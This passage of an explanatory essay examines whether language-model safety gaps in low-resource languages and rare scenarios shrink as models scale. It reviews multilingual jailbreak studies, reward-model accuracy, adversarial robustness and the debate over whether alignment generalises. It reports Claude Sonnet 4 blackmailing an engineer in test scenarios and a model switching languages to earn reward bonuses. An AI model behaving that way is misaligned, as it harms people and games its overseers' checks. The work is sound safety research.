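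These numbers are rough. Llama 3.3 is a later version than 3.1, so the two models differ in more than size. The smaller Llama also gave harmful answers more often than it understood the requests. This is possible because the annotators scored harm and understanding separately, and it may be partly because the model sometimes just repeated the request.

In Nigerian Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, harmful answers fell from 46% with the smaller Llama to 31% with the larger one. If both languages go through the same stages, Pidgin may already be past its worst point. But the gap between Pidgin and English grew slightly, from 12 percentage points to 15.

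Understanding a harmful request isn't sufficient for refusing it, at least in a small commercial model from 2024. GPT-4o mini refused 47% of the requests in English and 1% in Yoruba, even though it understood most of the Yoruba. Gemini 2.0 Flash fits the opposing account, in which a model that understands enough Yoruba to explain how to poison someone can also tell that the request is about poisoning, which it has already learned to refuse. Anyanwu and colleagues could not tell which of Google's training choices made the difference.

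The dangerous stage matters more the longer it lasts. If models start refusing at the next size up, the stage is short in each language. But if models keep becoming competent in new contexts as they scale, there will always be some context in which they have just become useful and don't yet refuse.

### Where added capacity goes

Lucas and colleagues argue that scaling amplifies what is already abundant, so the disparity will widen because English data is plentiful and safety data in other languages is scarce. Their reasoning resembles the ranking that Huang and colleagues derived for pretraining, but it depends on how often a kind of request appears in the safety data.

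Common cases run out of room to improve, which is a problem for this premise. GPT-4 already refused 99% of plain harmful requests in English in 2023. If safety training works like the pretraining runs that Huang and colleagues studied, added capacity goes to the rare cases once the model handles the common ones well, and the gap should eventually close.

This is a good objection, but it applies best to blunt requests. Safety data also cover resisting jailbreaks, avoiding over-refusal and handling ambiguous questions, and models still have plenty of room to improve at all of these in English. The objection also holds only if the safety data contain some examples of rare cases to learn from.

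Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, found that safety training reduced harmful answers more in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones. They gave harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 7B in five languages of each kind, before and after Meta's safety training, and excluded irrelevant answers. Before the training, 77.4% of the remaining answers were harmful in the high-resource languages and 80.4% in the low-resource ones. Afterwards the rates were 35.6% and 57.0%, so the gap grew from 3 percentage points to 21.

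Irrelevant answers also affect this comparison. The safety-trained model followed 91% of requests in the high-resource languages but only 37% in the low-resource ones, where, like the small model in the invented example, it often failed to understand what it was being asked to do. It gave harmful answers to about 32% of all requests in the high-resource languages and 21% in the low-resource ones, so the low-resource languages look safer by that measure.

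This experiment shows that common languages gained more from safety training, but it can't show whether they gain more from a larger model, because the model's size never changed. Two of the more direct tests, Lingua-SafetyBench for languages and MiJaBench for minority groups, report gaps that widen with model size.

### Too many cases to patch

A developer could respond by finding the rare failures and fixing them one at a time. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that this cannot work when most of the risk lies in the long tail. He imagines engineers who test a self-driving car and fix each fault as it appears. They soon fix the simple faults, and those that remain come from interactions between subsystems. If any six of the car's 100 subsystems can interact in a new way, he counts 100⁶, or a trillion, places where a problem could arise. Ignoring order and repetition reduces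 this to about 1.2 billion, which is still too many to fix individually, and fixing one does not fix the others. The number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of dimensions along which they vary.

The same holds for conversations: a developer who tests every language and every subject separately has still tested very few of the combinations.

Readers of Wentworth's essay replied that failures can be numerous without being likely. A car that is safe on 99% of trips mostly fails for simple reasons, such as mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. One commenter added that the failure rate only has to be low enough for the job. Large technology companies release software full of bugs, fix problems as they come up and still create enormous value. Self-driving cars need a much lower failure rate, but some rate is good enough for them too, and testing might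 achieve it. Wentworth answered that if even one in a hundred of the technology companies' bugs killed somebody, lawsuits would have put the companies out of business years ago.

Both are probably right about different harms. It may be tolerable for a chatbot to repeat a mild stereotype once in 100,000 conversations, but a popular model has so many conversations every day that giving real help with a biological weapon at the same rate is not tolerable.

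Fixing the most common kinds of failure removes nearly all failures if the tail of rarer kinds is light, but a large share would remain even after a million fixes if the tail is as heavy as the one estimated for skills from Pythia. Nobody has measured how heavy the tail is for safety failures.

The commenter also argued that an AI system capable of deliberately causing a catastrophe would have to generalise very well, since it could not have practised on earlier catastrophes, and that a system that generalises that well should handle rare situations too. The commenter allowed one exception, that the system's abilities might generalise while its alignment did not.

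### Do capabilities generalise further than alignment?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this exception will happen. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he wrote that one of the most central technical challenges is that capabilities generalise better than alignment. He expects that some team will eventually build an AI whose abilities carry over to situations far outside its training but whose good behaviour does not.

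A more recent essay from the AI company Goodfire, *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, gives two reasons for thinking so. One is that general capability helps with nearly any training task, so even a badly designed task tends to make a model smarter. Good values don't have this advantage. For example, if the people rating a model's answers reward agreeableness a little more than sincerity, training will favour agreeableness.

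The other reason is that mistakes of ability tend to produce errors that the model can notice and correct. For example, a model that has learned a false rule that logarithms usually begin with the digit 2 will get inconsistent results when it uses the rule in an engineering calculation, and it can trace the error. But if a model has learned to want people to depend on it, no result will contradict that desire, and the model will judge it by the values it already has. Similarly, a model that misreads a Yoruba sentence may notice when the rest of the conversation stops making sense, but it gets no such signal when it complies with a Yoruba request it should refuse.

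Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, has made the best-known case for the opposite view, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. He mainly argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. People can tell that a famine is bad without knowing how to end one, so their values extend far beyond their abilities. Pretraining text also contains many human moral judgments, and a model learns much about what people value long before it can do anything dangerous. On this view, a model can usually identify an unusual crime as a crime some time before it is competent enough to help with it.

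Wentworth objects to this kind of argument because an AI could know what people want without being built to do it. Even if unlimited data and computing power let an AI predict the world, including human opinions, as well as possible, its designers would still have to connect those predictions to its behaviour. He nevertheless put the chance that alignment comes more or less by default at 20% or higher. That estimate is compatible with Millidge being right in practice, if training reliably makes that connection.

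Multilingual tests are a small-scale check on the dispute between Soares and Millidge, but they can't settle it, because the two men are mainly concerned with systems much more capable than the ones tested in Yoruba. GPT-4o mini's ability carried over to Yoruba but its refusals did not, as Soares would predict. In Gemini 2.0 Flash, both carried over fairly well. Millidge's premise that judging is the easier task can also be tested, because developers already train models to judge.

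### Can reward models judge in little-used languages?

A reward model is trained to score answers, usually on pairs in which people have marked the better one. Developers use its scores as feedback when they train a chat model by reinforcement learning. A common test measures how often it gives the right answer a higher score than the wrong one, so random guessing would get 50%.

Lucas and colleagues state that reward models score only 49–50% in low-resource languages, "regardless of model scale". They argue that this directly refutes the idea that scale will solve safety, because if the feedback is noise, more computing power just optimises the wrong thing. They cite two studies for the figure, but say that it comes primarily from Shen and colleagues and needs independent replication.

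Shen and colleagues reported accuracy of 49.4% in low-resource languages (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu) and 63.3% in high-resource languages. With an improved training method, the figures were 49.9% and 65.9%. They all come from a single reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on English preference data that had been machine-translated. Results from one model size can't show that accuracy is the same at every scale. Some of the errors may also come from the translation, because garbled answers are hard for any judge to compare.

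In that experiment, the weak reward model had the expected effect. Reinforcement learning with its scores cut the harmful rate from 77.4% to 66.0% in the high-resource languages, but only from 80.4% to 78.0% in the low-resource ones. Shen and colleagues blamed this on a shortage of pretraining text in the low-resource languages. When they took a version of the model with extra multilingual pretraining and trained it on example answers, the harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both groups, so the gap between them stayed the same.

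The other study that the position paper cites, *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), doesn't contain the figure. It tested reward models with 3 to 104 billion parameters in 23 languages. Average accuracy ranged from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese, and the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, averaged 83.5%. The study also couldn't have confirmed chance-level accuracy in languages like Hausa, because none of its 23 languages counts as low-resource, according to *Lost in Translation* (2026), which reused the list.

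Newer results for the same languages are much better, but they show a different fault. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) found in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* that evaluators' accuracy at picking the better of two answers was often above 90%, yet they gave the same content higher scores in languages with less text on the web. One reward model picked correctly 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. With a single cut-off for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones, and the extra acceptances included answers it had correctly ranked as worse. Larger judges also showed the bias.

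This matters most for filters that apply one threshold to every language, because they would let through more harmful content in less common languages. It should matter less when training compares several answers to the same prompt in the same language, because a bonus given equally to every answer cancels out. But Zhou and colleagues warn that a model could learn to switch languages to get the bonus.

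Azime and colleagues tried using a general chat model as the judge while building AfriGuard, with 50 prompts in each language. Up to 70% of the judgments on unsafe prompts in African languages failed or were blocked.

So judging seems manageable in languages with a moderate amount of text, which favours Millidge. For languages like Hausa, the evidence for chance-level accuracy comes from one small model from early 2024. It is still unclear whether larger reward models do better there, and finding out will require tests at several sizes on preference data that native speakers have written or checked.

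## The view that the coverage of safety training decides, not size

On the third view, a model behaves safely in a rare situation when its safety training contained that situation or something close to it. A developer who wants a chatbot to be safer in Hausa would therefore gain much more from adding Hausa to the current model's safety data than from training a larger model.

Researchers could test this view by training models of several sizes on several safety datasets and comparing how much model size and safety data each affect the gap between common and rare cases. The view would be wrong if the gap closed as models grew while their safety data stayed in English, or if adding examples in a rare language barely changed the gap.

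### Two sizes and four mixes of languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani came close to running this experiment in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They built RefusEU, a dataset of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. They classify English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource, and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource. Even Latvian, however, has far more text online than Hausa.

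The researchers started with 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 that other developers had altered to remove refusals. They then used preference optimisation to teach the models to refuse again, using a different mix of languages in each training run. Each language in a mix had 2,889 examples. They tested the models on 1,400 new requests per language, written in ten adversarial styles.

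The table gives the average unsafe-response rate in low-resource languages and the gap, in percentage points, between that rate and the one in high-resource languages. The last row shows the models as Meta released them, with their original safety training.

| Safety data | 8B: low-resource rate | 8B: gap | 70B: low-resource rate | 70B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 3.3% | 1.5 | 9.1% | 7.9 |
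| Six high-resource languages | 3.9% | 1.3 | 5.2% | 4.6 |
| All except English | 2.9% | 1.5 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| All 12 languages | 6.0% | 4.9 | 0.8% | 0.6 |
| Meta's own | 18.5% | 16.5 | 4.4% | 2.8 |

The 70-billion-parameter model behaved as the view predicts. Switching from English-only data to data in all 12 languages nearly closed the gap and cut the unsafe-response rate in Slovenian from 19.8% to 1.5%. But the same change made the 8-billion-parameter model less safe in the low-resource languages. The paper's text describes the 12-language mix as the safest for both sizes, but its figures show that this mix was the least safe of the four for the smaller model.

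The effect of size also depended on the data. With English-only data, the larger model was almost three times as likely as the smaller one to comply in the low-resource languages. With data in all 12 languages, it was about an eighth as likely as the smaller one.

The strict version of the claim doesn't hold here, because model size affected the gap about as much as the training data did. Switching from English-only data to all 12 languages shifted the gap by 7.3 points in the larger model and 3.4 in the smaller one. Changing the model size shifted it by 6.4 points with English-only data and 4.3 with all 12 languages. The results better fit the weaker claim that a larger model benefits more from broad safety data and, without it, can be worse than a smaller one.

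Meta's released models are harder to reconcile with this view. The gap shrank from 16.5 points in the smaller model to 2.8 in the larger one, the biggest change in the table. Both models belong to the same generation, although Meta may not have given them identical safety data.

Adding languages also added examples, up to 12 times as many, which could explain some of the improvement but probably not most of it. Going from English to six high-resource languages multiplied the examples by six and cut the larger model's rate in low-resource languages from 9.1% to 5.2%. Adding the six low-resource languages only doubled the examples, but cut the rate to 0.8%.

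Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter model on one language at a time, keeping the amount of training constant. The results go against the view, because in four of the six low-resource languages, training on English gave a lower unsafe-response rate than training on the language itself. In Latvian, for example, the rate was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training.

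One possible reason is that the small model often stopped answering in the user's language after English-only training. The share of answers in the right language dropped by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. If the model switched to English, it could use the refusals it had just learned in that language. The 70-billion-parameter model nearly always kept to the user's language, so its results are better evidence of whether refusals carry over from English to other languages.

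The effects of safety training carried over best between related languages. After training on Czech alone, the small model gave unsafe responses 3.9% of the time in Polish but 18.8% of the time in Latvian. A developer might be able to cover several related languages with examples in one of them.

Training on the extra languages reduced general ability only slightly. On Global MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many languages, training on all 12 lowered the average score from 73.0 to 72.7 in the larger model and from 52.4 to 52.0 in the smaller. The quality of written answers fell more, especially in the smaller model's low-resource languages, where both fluency and correctness declined. The researchers don't report how often the models refuse harmless requests, which is a serious omission because the preferred answer in every training pair was a refusal.

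### What the available safety data contain

If coverage matters this much to larger models, the data available to developers matters too. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 20 public datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French, which they treat as low-, mid- and high-resource languages. They assessed each language within a dataset separately, because a dataset advertised as covering 14 languages may hold only a few hundred machine-translated items in one of them.

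The auditors looked for six kinds of gap:

- *provenance*: translated or synthetic text in place of text that native speakers wrote;
- *annotation*: missing or low agreement between the people who labelled the data;
- *access*: data that developers can't get or have no licence to use;
- *harm coverage*: kinds of harm that the data leave out;
- *reuse*: the same text appearing in several datasets;
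- *measured quality*: differences between languages that went through the same process.

Provenance and access got steadily worse from French to Swahili to Hausa, closely matching the languages' resource levels. The paper on TukaBench, the African-language benchmark described earlier, lists 986 Hausa items, but the public release contains 300. Measured quality was also lower for Hausa. In one project that used the same translation and checking steps for both languages, the Swahili policy documents scored 93.3 for translation quality and the Hausa ones scored 66.4. The project released the Hausa documents even though they fell below its own minimum of 70.

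Coverage across harms follows a less clear pattern. The table shows the best kind of data that Onuoha and colleagues found for each harm. An adapted translation is one that native speakers have adjusted to local culture.

| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted translation | Native |
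| Extremism | None | Native, partial | Translation |
| Sexual content | Translation | Adapted translation | Native |
| Misinformation | Translation or synthetic | Native | Translation |

Because the self-harm cell is empty, a developer who wanted the Hausa crisis message in its safety data would have found nothing in this collection to start from, not even a translation. A translation from English might have missed the usual Hausa expressions anyway, because people often speak about suicide indirectly.

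The amount of text in each language can't explain why Swahili has native misinformation data and French has none. Researchers created the Swahili data in response to misinformation around a particular election. Annotators also agreed least in Swahili, where agreement scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.55 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.66 and 0.75 in the two Hausa datasets that reported any. The 0.13 came from a careful project that recruited local fact-checkers but had them apply a severity scale designed for comparing countries. Reuse was also worst in Swahili, where four datasets share much of the same pool of tweets under different labels, and one of them presents 101,014 items that come almost entirely from earlier collections.

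Onuoha and colleagues conclude that some gaps depend less on a language's resources than on the interests and capacity of the people who research it. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to improve coverage, because a small group of researchers can produce a dataset even though they can't increase the amount of Hausa text on the web.

The audit doesn't show that thin coverage makes models unsafe, because Onuoha and colleagues trained no models. Many of the datasets are tests or collections of labelled posts that a developer would need to rework before training a chatbot on them. The large companies' private data may also be different.

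### Size with and without robustness training

Robustness research also compares the effects of size and training. A robust model keeps giving the right answer when someone alters an input to make it fail. These deliberate attacks are different from rare situations, but the research covers many more model sizes than RefusEU.

Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers built from Pythia models with between 7 million and 1 billion parameters in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a study from the safety research organisation FAR.AI. Without robustness training, larger models tended to be more robust, but the effect was weak. Chance differences between training runs could outweigh a doubling in size, and sometimes even a tenfold increase. The researchers then used adversarial training, repeatedly attacking the models and adding the attacked examples to the training data with correct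 labels. After that, the larger models were almost always more robust.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), a fuller study from the same organisation, extended the range to 14 billion parameters and added a second model family. Increasing size alone still did not reliably improve robustness. In one spam detection comparison, a model more than 50 times larger was less robust.

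With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power to reach a given level of robustness. Models of every size eventually resisted more than 95% of the attacks they had trained against. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in pretraining, where small models mostly caught up with larger ones once a rare task appeared more often.

This is some evidence for the earlier suggestion that larger models may need fewer safety examples, although nobody has shown it for refusals in a rare language. If they do, large companies would benefit substantially, because they have plenty of computing power but few safety examples in Hausa.

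Howe and colleagues also tested the models on attacks that were not used in training. Larger models kept more of their robustness when the new attack differed moderately from the old ones, but no model of any size reliably resisted attacks that differed a lot. Size therefore seems to help training generalise to new attacks, up to a limit.

### When training fails to carry over

OpenAI found a similar limit when it tried to shape a model's behaviour before safety training. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment with midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the later training that turns a model into an assistant. OpenAI made three versions of a model about the size of its o4-mini. One trained on 230,000 documents, such as invented news articles and film plots, in which AI systems behave well. Another trained on the same number of documents in which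 they behave badly, and the third skipped midtraining. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training, so that any difference between them would come from the documents.

The results depended on how closely a test resembled the documents:

- On multiple-choice questions about similar fictional scenarios, the version with good examples did best and the one with bad examples did worst. The differences were smaller on questions drawn from an AI safety textbook.
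- In seven chat tests, the two versions usually scored about the same. The version with good examples did better on a blackmail scenario, but the one with bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being.
- In tests where the model acted on its own with tools, the three versions had no significant difference on average.

Both versions trained on documents about AI behaviour did at least as well as the third in every chat test. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made the topic more salient, however the AI in them behaved.

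This result is evidence against the idea that a model only needs to see good behaviour described in one kind of setting. It is not evidence for or against the claim about size, because all three versions were the same size. The company also notes that 340 million tokens of such documents may have been too few, or that this training stage may have come too late.

### Teaching reasons as well as answers

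Safety training may carry over poorly because most refusals in safety data follow a formula, an apology and then a statement that the model can't help. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), researchers trained models to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or a fixed piece of unrelated text. The models learned either response within about 100 training steps and also gave it to new harmful requests. A model can evidently learn such a refusal as a set phrase, without learning what makes the request harmful.

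Pairs of better and worse answers have a related problem. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that people can prefer an answer for several unrelated or even conflicting reasons. Suppose they prefer one that declines to say which medicines are dangerous together. They may have worried about an overdose, thought the user sounded distressed, or found the other answer badly written. These reasons have different implications for how to answer a pharmacist who asks the same question, but the pair alone doesn't show which one applied.

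A model trained only on refusals may not use all the safety knowledge it has. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on as few as 800 harmful requests paired with refusals. It then refused similar requests well but did poorly on unfamiliar, adversarial ones. The unsafe-response rate on these fell sharply when the researchers sampled up to 128 answers per request and kept the best, so the model could often produce a safe answer but didn't do so reliably. Training it to reason through each request under written guidelines before answering made it more reliable on unfamiliar requests.

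*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that a similar method, training on 5,000 examples that reason through safety policies, raised the share of safe answers from 76% to 96% on familiar kinds of request and from 31% to 86% on unfamiliar kinds. The comparison is with the model before this training, so ordinary safety examples would have produced some of the gain. But the study also reports that ordinary safety training carried over less well to unfamiliar kinds of request.

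In fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes took harmful actions that served its goals, such as blackmailing an engineer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in the coverage of the model's safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, while in the scenarios the model acted on its own with software tools.

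Filling that gap with examples helped only a little. The researchers trained the model on about 10,000 examples of it behaving well in scenarios much like the tests, and the rate of harmful actions fell from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

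Another dataset consisted of conversations in which the user, not the model, faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of the near-copies of the test, and they improved behaviour more on a broader set of tests. This result depended heavily on the quality of the answers, which Claude rewrote to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how it wants the model to think and behave. Without the rewriting, the rate rose to 19%.

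Unlike OpenAI, Kutasov and colleagues also had success training on documents. Texts about the constitution and stories of admirable AI systems cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in related experiments the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's good examples helped with blackmail too, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic also wrote its documents around a detailed account of one character and followed them with training against harm, a step OpenAI deliberately left out.

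The training method may matter as well as the reasoning. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning without reasoning did better than models trained to imitate written reasoning, and models trained with both reinforcement learning and reasoning did best. Models that imitate examples, even well-reasoned ones, tend to overfit to the kinds of prompt in those examples.

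### Does anyone need a complete list?

The main objection to the coverage view, in line with Wentworth's argument, is that nobody can list every rare case in advance. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't train on every scenario in which Claude might misbehave. If coverage decides everything, models will always be unsafe in some situations.

The objection is weaker for languages than for moral dilemmas, because languages can be listed. There are about 7,000 of them, and covering them all at RefusEU's 2,889 examples each would take about 20 million examples. That is far more than exist, and most languages have no reliable machine translation, but the number is finite. Careful filtering can also reduce it. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes a Hindi project in which 40,000 carefully filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. Nobody could list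 every dilemma like that of the conjoined twins, or every combination of language, custom and personal crisis.

People who hold the coverage view can reply that safety training carries over to cases it didn't include, so developers need a good spread of cases rather than a full list. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for this. During a model's ordinary reinforcement learning at OpenAI, the researchers included a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The model did better on 44 of 53 tests than one with the same amount of training but none of these conversations. It improved on tests of deception and cheating in other fields even when all the added conversations were about health, and it improved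 on health even when none of them were about health or science.

The traits carried over broadly from one subject to another, but this doesn't show that they would carry over to a language that the model writes badly. In RefusEU, the 70-billion-parameter model refused harmful requests almost perfectly in English after English-only training but complied with a fifth of them in Slovenian. (Researchers have used MiJaBench to run a similar check for minority groups, training on some groups and testing on others.) Developers therefore still need examples in the language itself or a close relative. For unusual dilemmas in a language the model knows well, teaching it to reason about varied hard cases looks like the better approach.

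Developers also need to know whether carry-over has worked. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose treating good behaviour as a large population of separate requirements. Each has its own kind of situation, its own way of measuring failure and a threshold τ for how much failure is acceptable. The aim is to make this share as small as possible:

share of requirements violated = P(average loss on the requirement > τ).

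Their example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. A model that handles rare hazards much worse than another might still have the better average score because it predicts ordinary driving slightly better. If handling hazards is a separate requirement, doing better on wide, empty roads can't make up for failing it. The same would be true of a separate requirement for handling suicidal crises in Hausa.

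A developer can then train on some requirements and test on others, drawn at random from the same population. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate how many are enough. They score each violation by the square of how far the model misses the threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compare the average for all requirements with the average for those used in training. To estimate that difference to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, their simplest method uses

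N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε²

new requirements, with 1/ε examples of each. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 3,500 requirements with ten examples each, plus as many checks on the requirements used in training. The number doesn't depend on how many requirements exist, so a complete list isn't needed.

But the sample must come from the right population. As with random conversations, a sample of 3,500 will usually miss a very rare requirement, and it will never contain one that nobody thought to include. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also leave open when training on some requirements will carry over to others.

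The reply also partly supports the view that scale helps. If good behaviour carries over from common cases to rare ones, it matters whether larger models generalise further, and in the robustness experiments they did. Testing whether the same is true of safety would mean repeating experiments like Anthropic's at several model sizes with the same data. Kutasov and colleagues applied their methods to every Claude model from Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements, but they have no systematic evidence of how the methods work as models grow.

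## How the choice of measure can change the answer

People disagree about whether the gap between rare and common situations is closing partly because there are several reasonable ways to compare two unsafe-response rates. Two people can accept the same rates for every model and still reach different conclusions.

### Four ways to compare two rates

In an invented example, a small model complies with 40% of harmful requests in common situations and 60% in rare ones. A larger model complies with 4% and 12%.

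- The *absolute difference* is the rare rate minus the common rate. It shrinks from 20 percentage points to 8.
- The *ratio* is the rare rate divided by the common rate. It doubles from 1.5 to 3.
- The *odds ratio* is the odds of an unsafe answer in rare situations divided by the odds in common ones. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) It rises from 2.25 to about 3.3.
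- The *share of failures removed* is how much of the small model's unsafe-response rate the larger model eliminates. It is 90% in common situations and 80% in rare ones.

The gap between rare and common situations more than halves when measured as a difference in failure rates, but it widens by the other three measures. The larger model prevents more unsafe answers per 100 requests in rare situations (48, against 36 in common ones), but the smaller model also gave more unsafe answers there. The ratio of the rare failure rate to the common one falls only if the larger model removes a larger share of failures in rare situations than in common ones, so comparing ratios and comparing shares removed always give the same result on whether the gap narrows or widens.

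The ratio also depends on whether one counts unsafe answers or safe ones. The small model answers safely 1.5 times as often in common situations as in rare ones, and the larger model only 1.09 times as often, so a ratio of safe answers shows the gap almost closing. Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007), in *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, found the same effect in Brazil. Poor women there were over 20 times as likely as rich women to give birth without a skilled attendant, yet rich women were only 1.38 times as likely as poor women to have one. The odds ratio avoids the problem because switching from unsafe to safe answers only inverts it.

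Applying all four measures to three comparisons from earlier sections shows how often the choice matters:

| Comparison | Difference (points) | Ratio | Odds ratio | Failures removed, common and rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, English and African languages | 7.0 → 3.5 | 1.4 → 1.6 | 1.6 → 1.7 | 65% and 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B to 70B as Meta released them, European languages | 16.5 → 2.8 | 9 → 3 | 11 → 3 | 20% and 76% |
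| Llama 2 7B before and after safety training | 3.0 → 21.4 | 1.0 → 1.6 | 1.2 → 2.4 | 54% and 29% |

The choice of measure changes the answer only for the GPT comparison. By every measure, the gap narrows between the two sizes of Llama 3.1 and widens when Llama 2 goes through safety training.

### Which measure suits which purpose

Public health researchers have had the same argument about gaps between rich and poor patients. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, note that absolute and relative disparities can move in opposite directions when both groups' rates fall. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide to measuring inequality in maternal and child health, treats the two measures as complementary because they suit different questions.

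The difference is a better measure of harm to users than the ratio. In the invented example, the small model gives 200 more unsafe answers per 1,000 harmful requests in rare situations than it would at its rate in common situations, and the larger model gives 80 more. A ratio doesn't show these numbers. *The impact of alcohol taxation increase on all-cause mortality inequalities in Lithuania* points out that a ratio of 1.8 for a rare cause of death may matter less than a ratio of 1.2 for a common one.

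Someone concerned with fairness may reasonably care more about the ratio. If a Hausa speaker is three times as likely as an English speaker to get a dangerous answer, she may not be satisfied that both risks have fallen. But the ratio can be large even when both rates are tiny. If the common rate is one in a million and the rare rate is one in 100,000, the ratio is 10. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026), a theoretical paper, handles this by setting a floor c and dividing the rare rate by the common rate or c, whichever is larger. With a floor of 0.1%, the ratio of 10 becomes 0.01 and the disparity no longer shows. That seems right for mild stereotypes, but the same floor would be far too high for help with a biological weapon.

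Predicting the rare rate from the common rate requires a measure that stays constant as models change. Suppose a developer has tested the small model in full but knows only the larger model's common rate, which is 4%. A constant difference would put the larger model's rare rate at 24%, a constant ratio at 6%, and a constant odds ratio at 8.6%. The true figure is 12%, so all three predictions are wrong. Doctors face a similar problem when they predict how much a treatment will help patients at different levels of risk. They usually assume a constant ratio, but Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009) argue in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment* that this assumption has no theoretical basis. A constant ratio can also predict impossible rates above 100%, which a constant odds ratio never does. That makes the odds ratio a safer default, but only tests at several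 model sizes could show whether it stays constant.

### Floors and ceilings

If a model refuses almost nothing, its unsafe-response rate is close to 100% for every group, so the difference between groups is near zero and the ratio of their rates is near 1. The odds ratio can still be large; for example, rates of 99% and 99.9% give an odds ratio of about 10.

Houweling and colleagues calculated how large the difference and ratio between two equal-sized groups can be at a given overall rate. If the overall rate is 90%, the difference can't exceed 20 points and the ratio can't exceed 1.25. They describe low ratios at high overall rates as "a necessity, not an accomplishment". At an overall rate of 50%, the difference can reach 100 points. At very low rates, the difference must be small again, but the ratio has no upper limit.

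This affects how to test learning theory's prediction that the gap between common and rare cases widens and then closes as models grow. The difference between the two has to be small when a model complies with nearly everything or refuses nearly everything, so a rise and fall between those points is weak evidence for the theory. A peak at larger model sizes for rarer cases would be stronger evidence, because these limits don't require it.

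The limits don't account for every gap, however. In data from 43 low- and middle-income countries, ratios of child mortality tended to be higher where overall mortality was lower, but Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan had comparatively low mortality and ratios of only 1.15 and 1.01. The ratio therefore need not rise as models become safer.

Comparing groups at a similar overall level avoids much of the problem. Skilled attendants were present at about 55% of births in both Malawi and Peru, but the gap between rich and poor was 23 percentage points in Malawi and 60 in Peru. Researchers could likewise compare two models with the same overall unsafe-response rate. If they can't find such a pair, they can at least report the overall rate alongside the gap.

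### When incomprehension passes for safety

As the Yoruba results showed, a model that understands a language poorly can have a lower rate of unsafe responses in that language, which can hide or even reverse a gap.

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful requests in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. He left the 25 copyright requests out of the results because they measured ability instead of safety. The model reproduced English song lyrics on request but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. On the other 75 requests, it gave no unsafe answers in English and between five and eight in each of the other languages.

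Anyanwu and colleagues tested the same model and found the opposite, with harmful answers to 34% of requests in English and 11% in Yoruba. They used different requests from Gaikwad and had native speakers score the answers, while he used a small automated classifier. His highest Yoruba figure, 24% on one group of requests, rests on six answers that no Yoruba speaker has checked. Because the tests differ so much, it is uncertain even for this one model whether harmful answers are more common in English or in Yoruba.

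The right way to count depends on the purpose. The unsafe-response rate over all requests shows how much harm the model does now, while the rate among the requests it understood is a better guide to what a more capable model might do.

Besides adding harmless requests to the test, researchers can give the model two ready-made answers and compare the probabilities it assigns to each, as *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* does. The model doesn't have to write anything, so researchers can't mistake bad grammar for caution. But this only measures which of the two answers gets the higher probability, and the model may behave differently when it has to write its own.

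### Translation, judges and over-refusal

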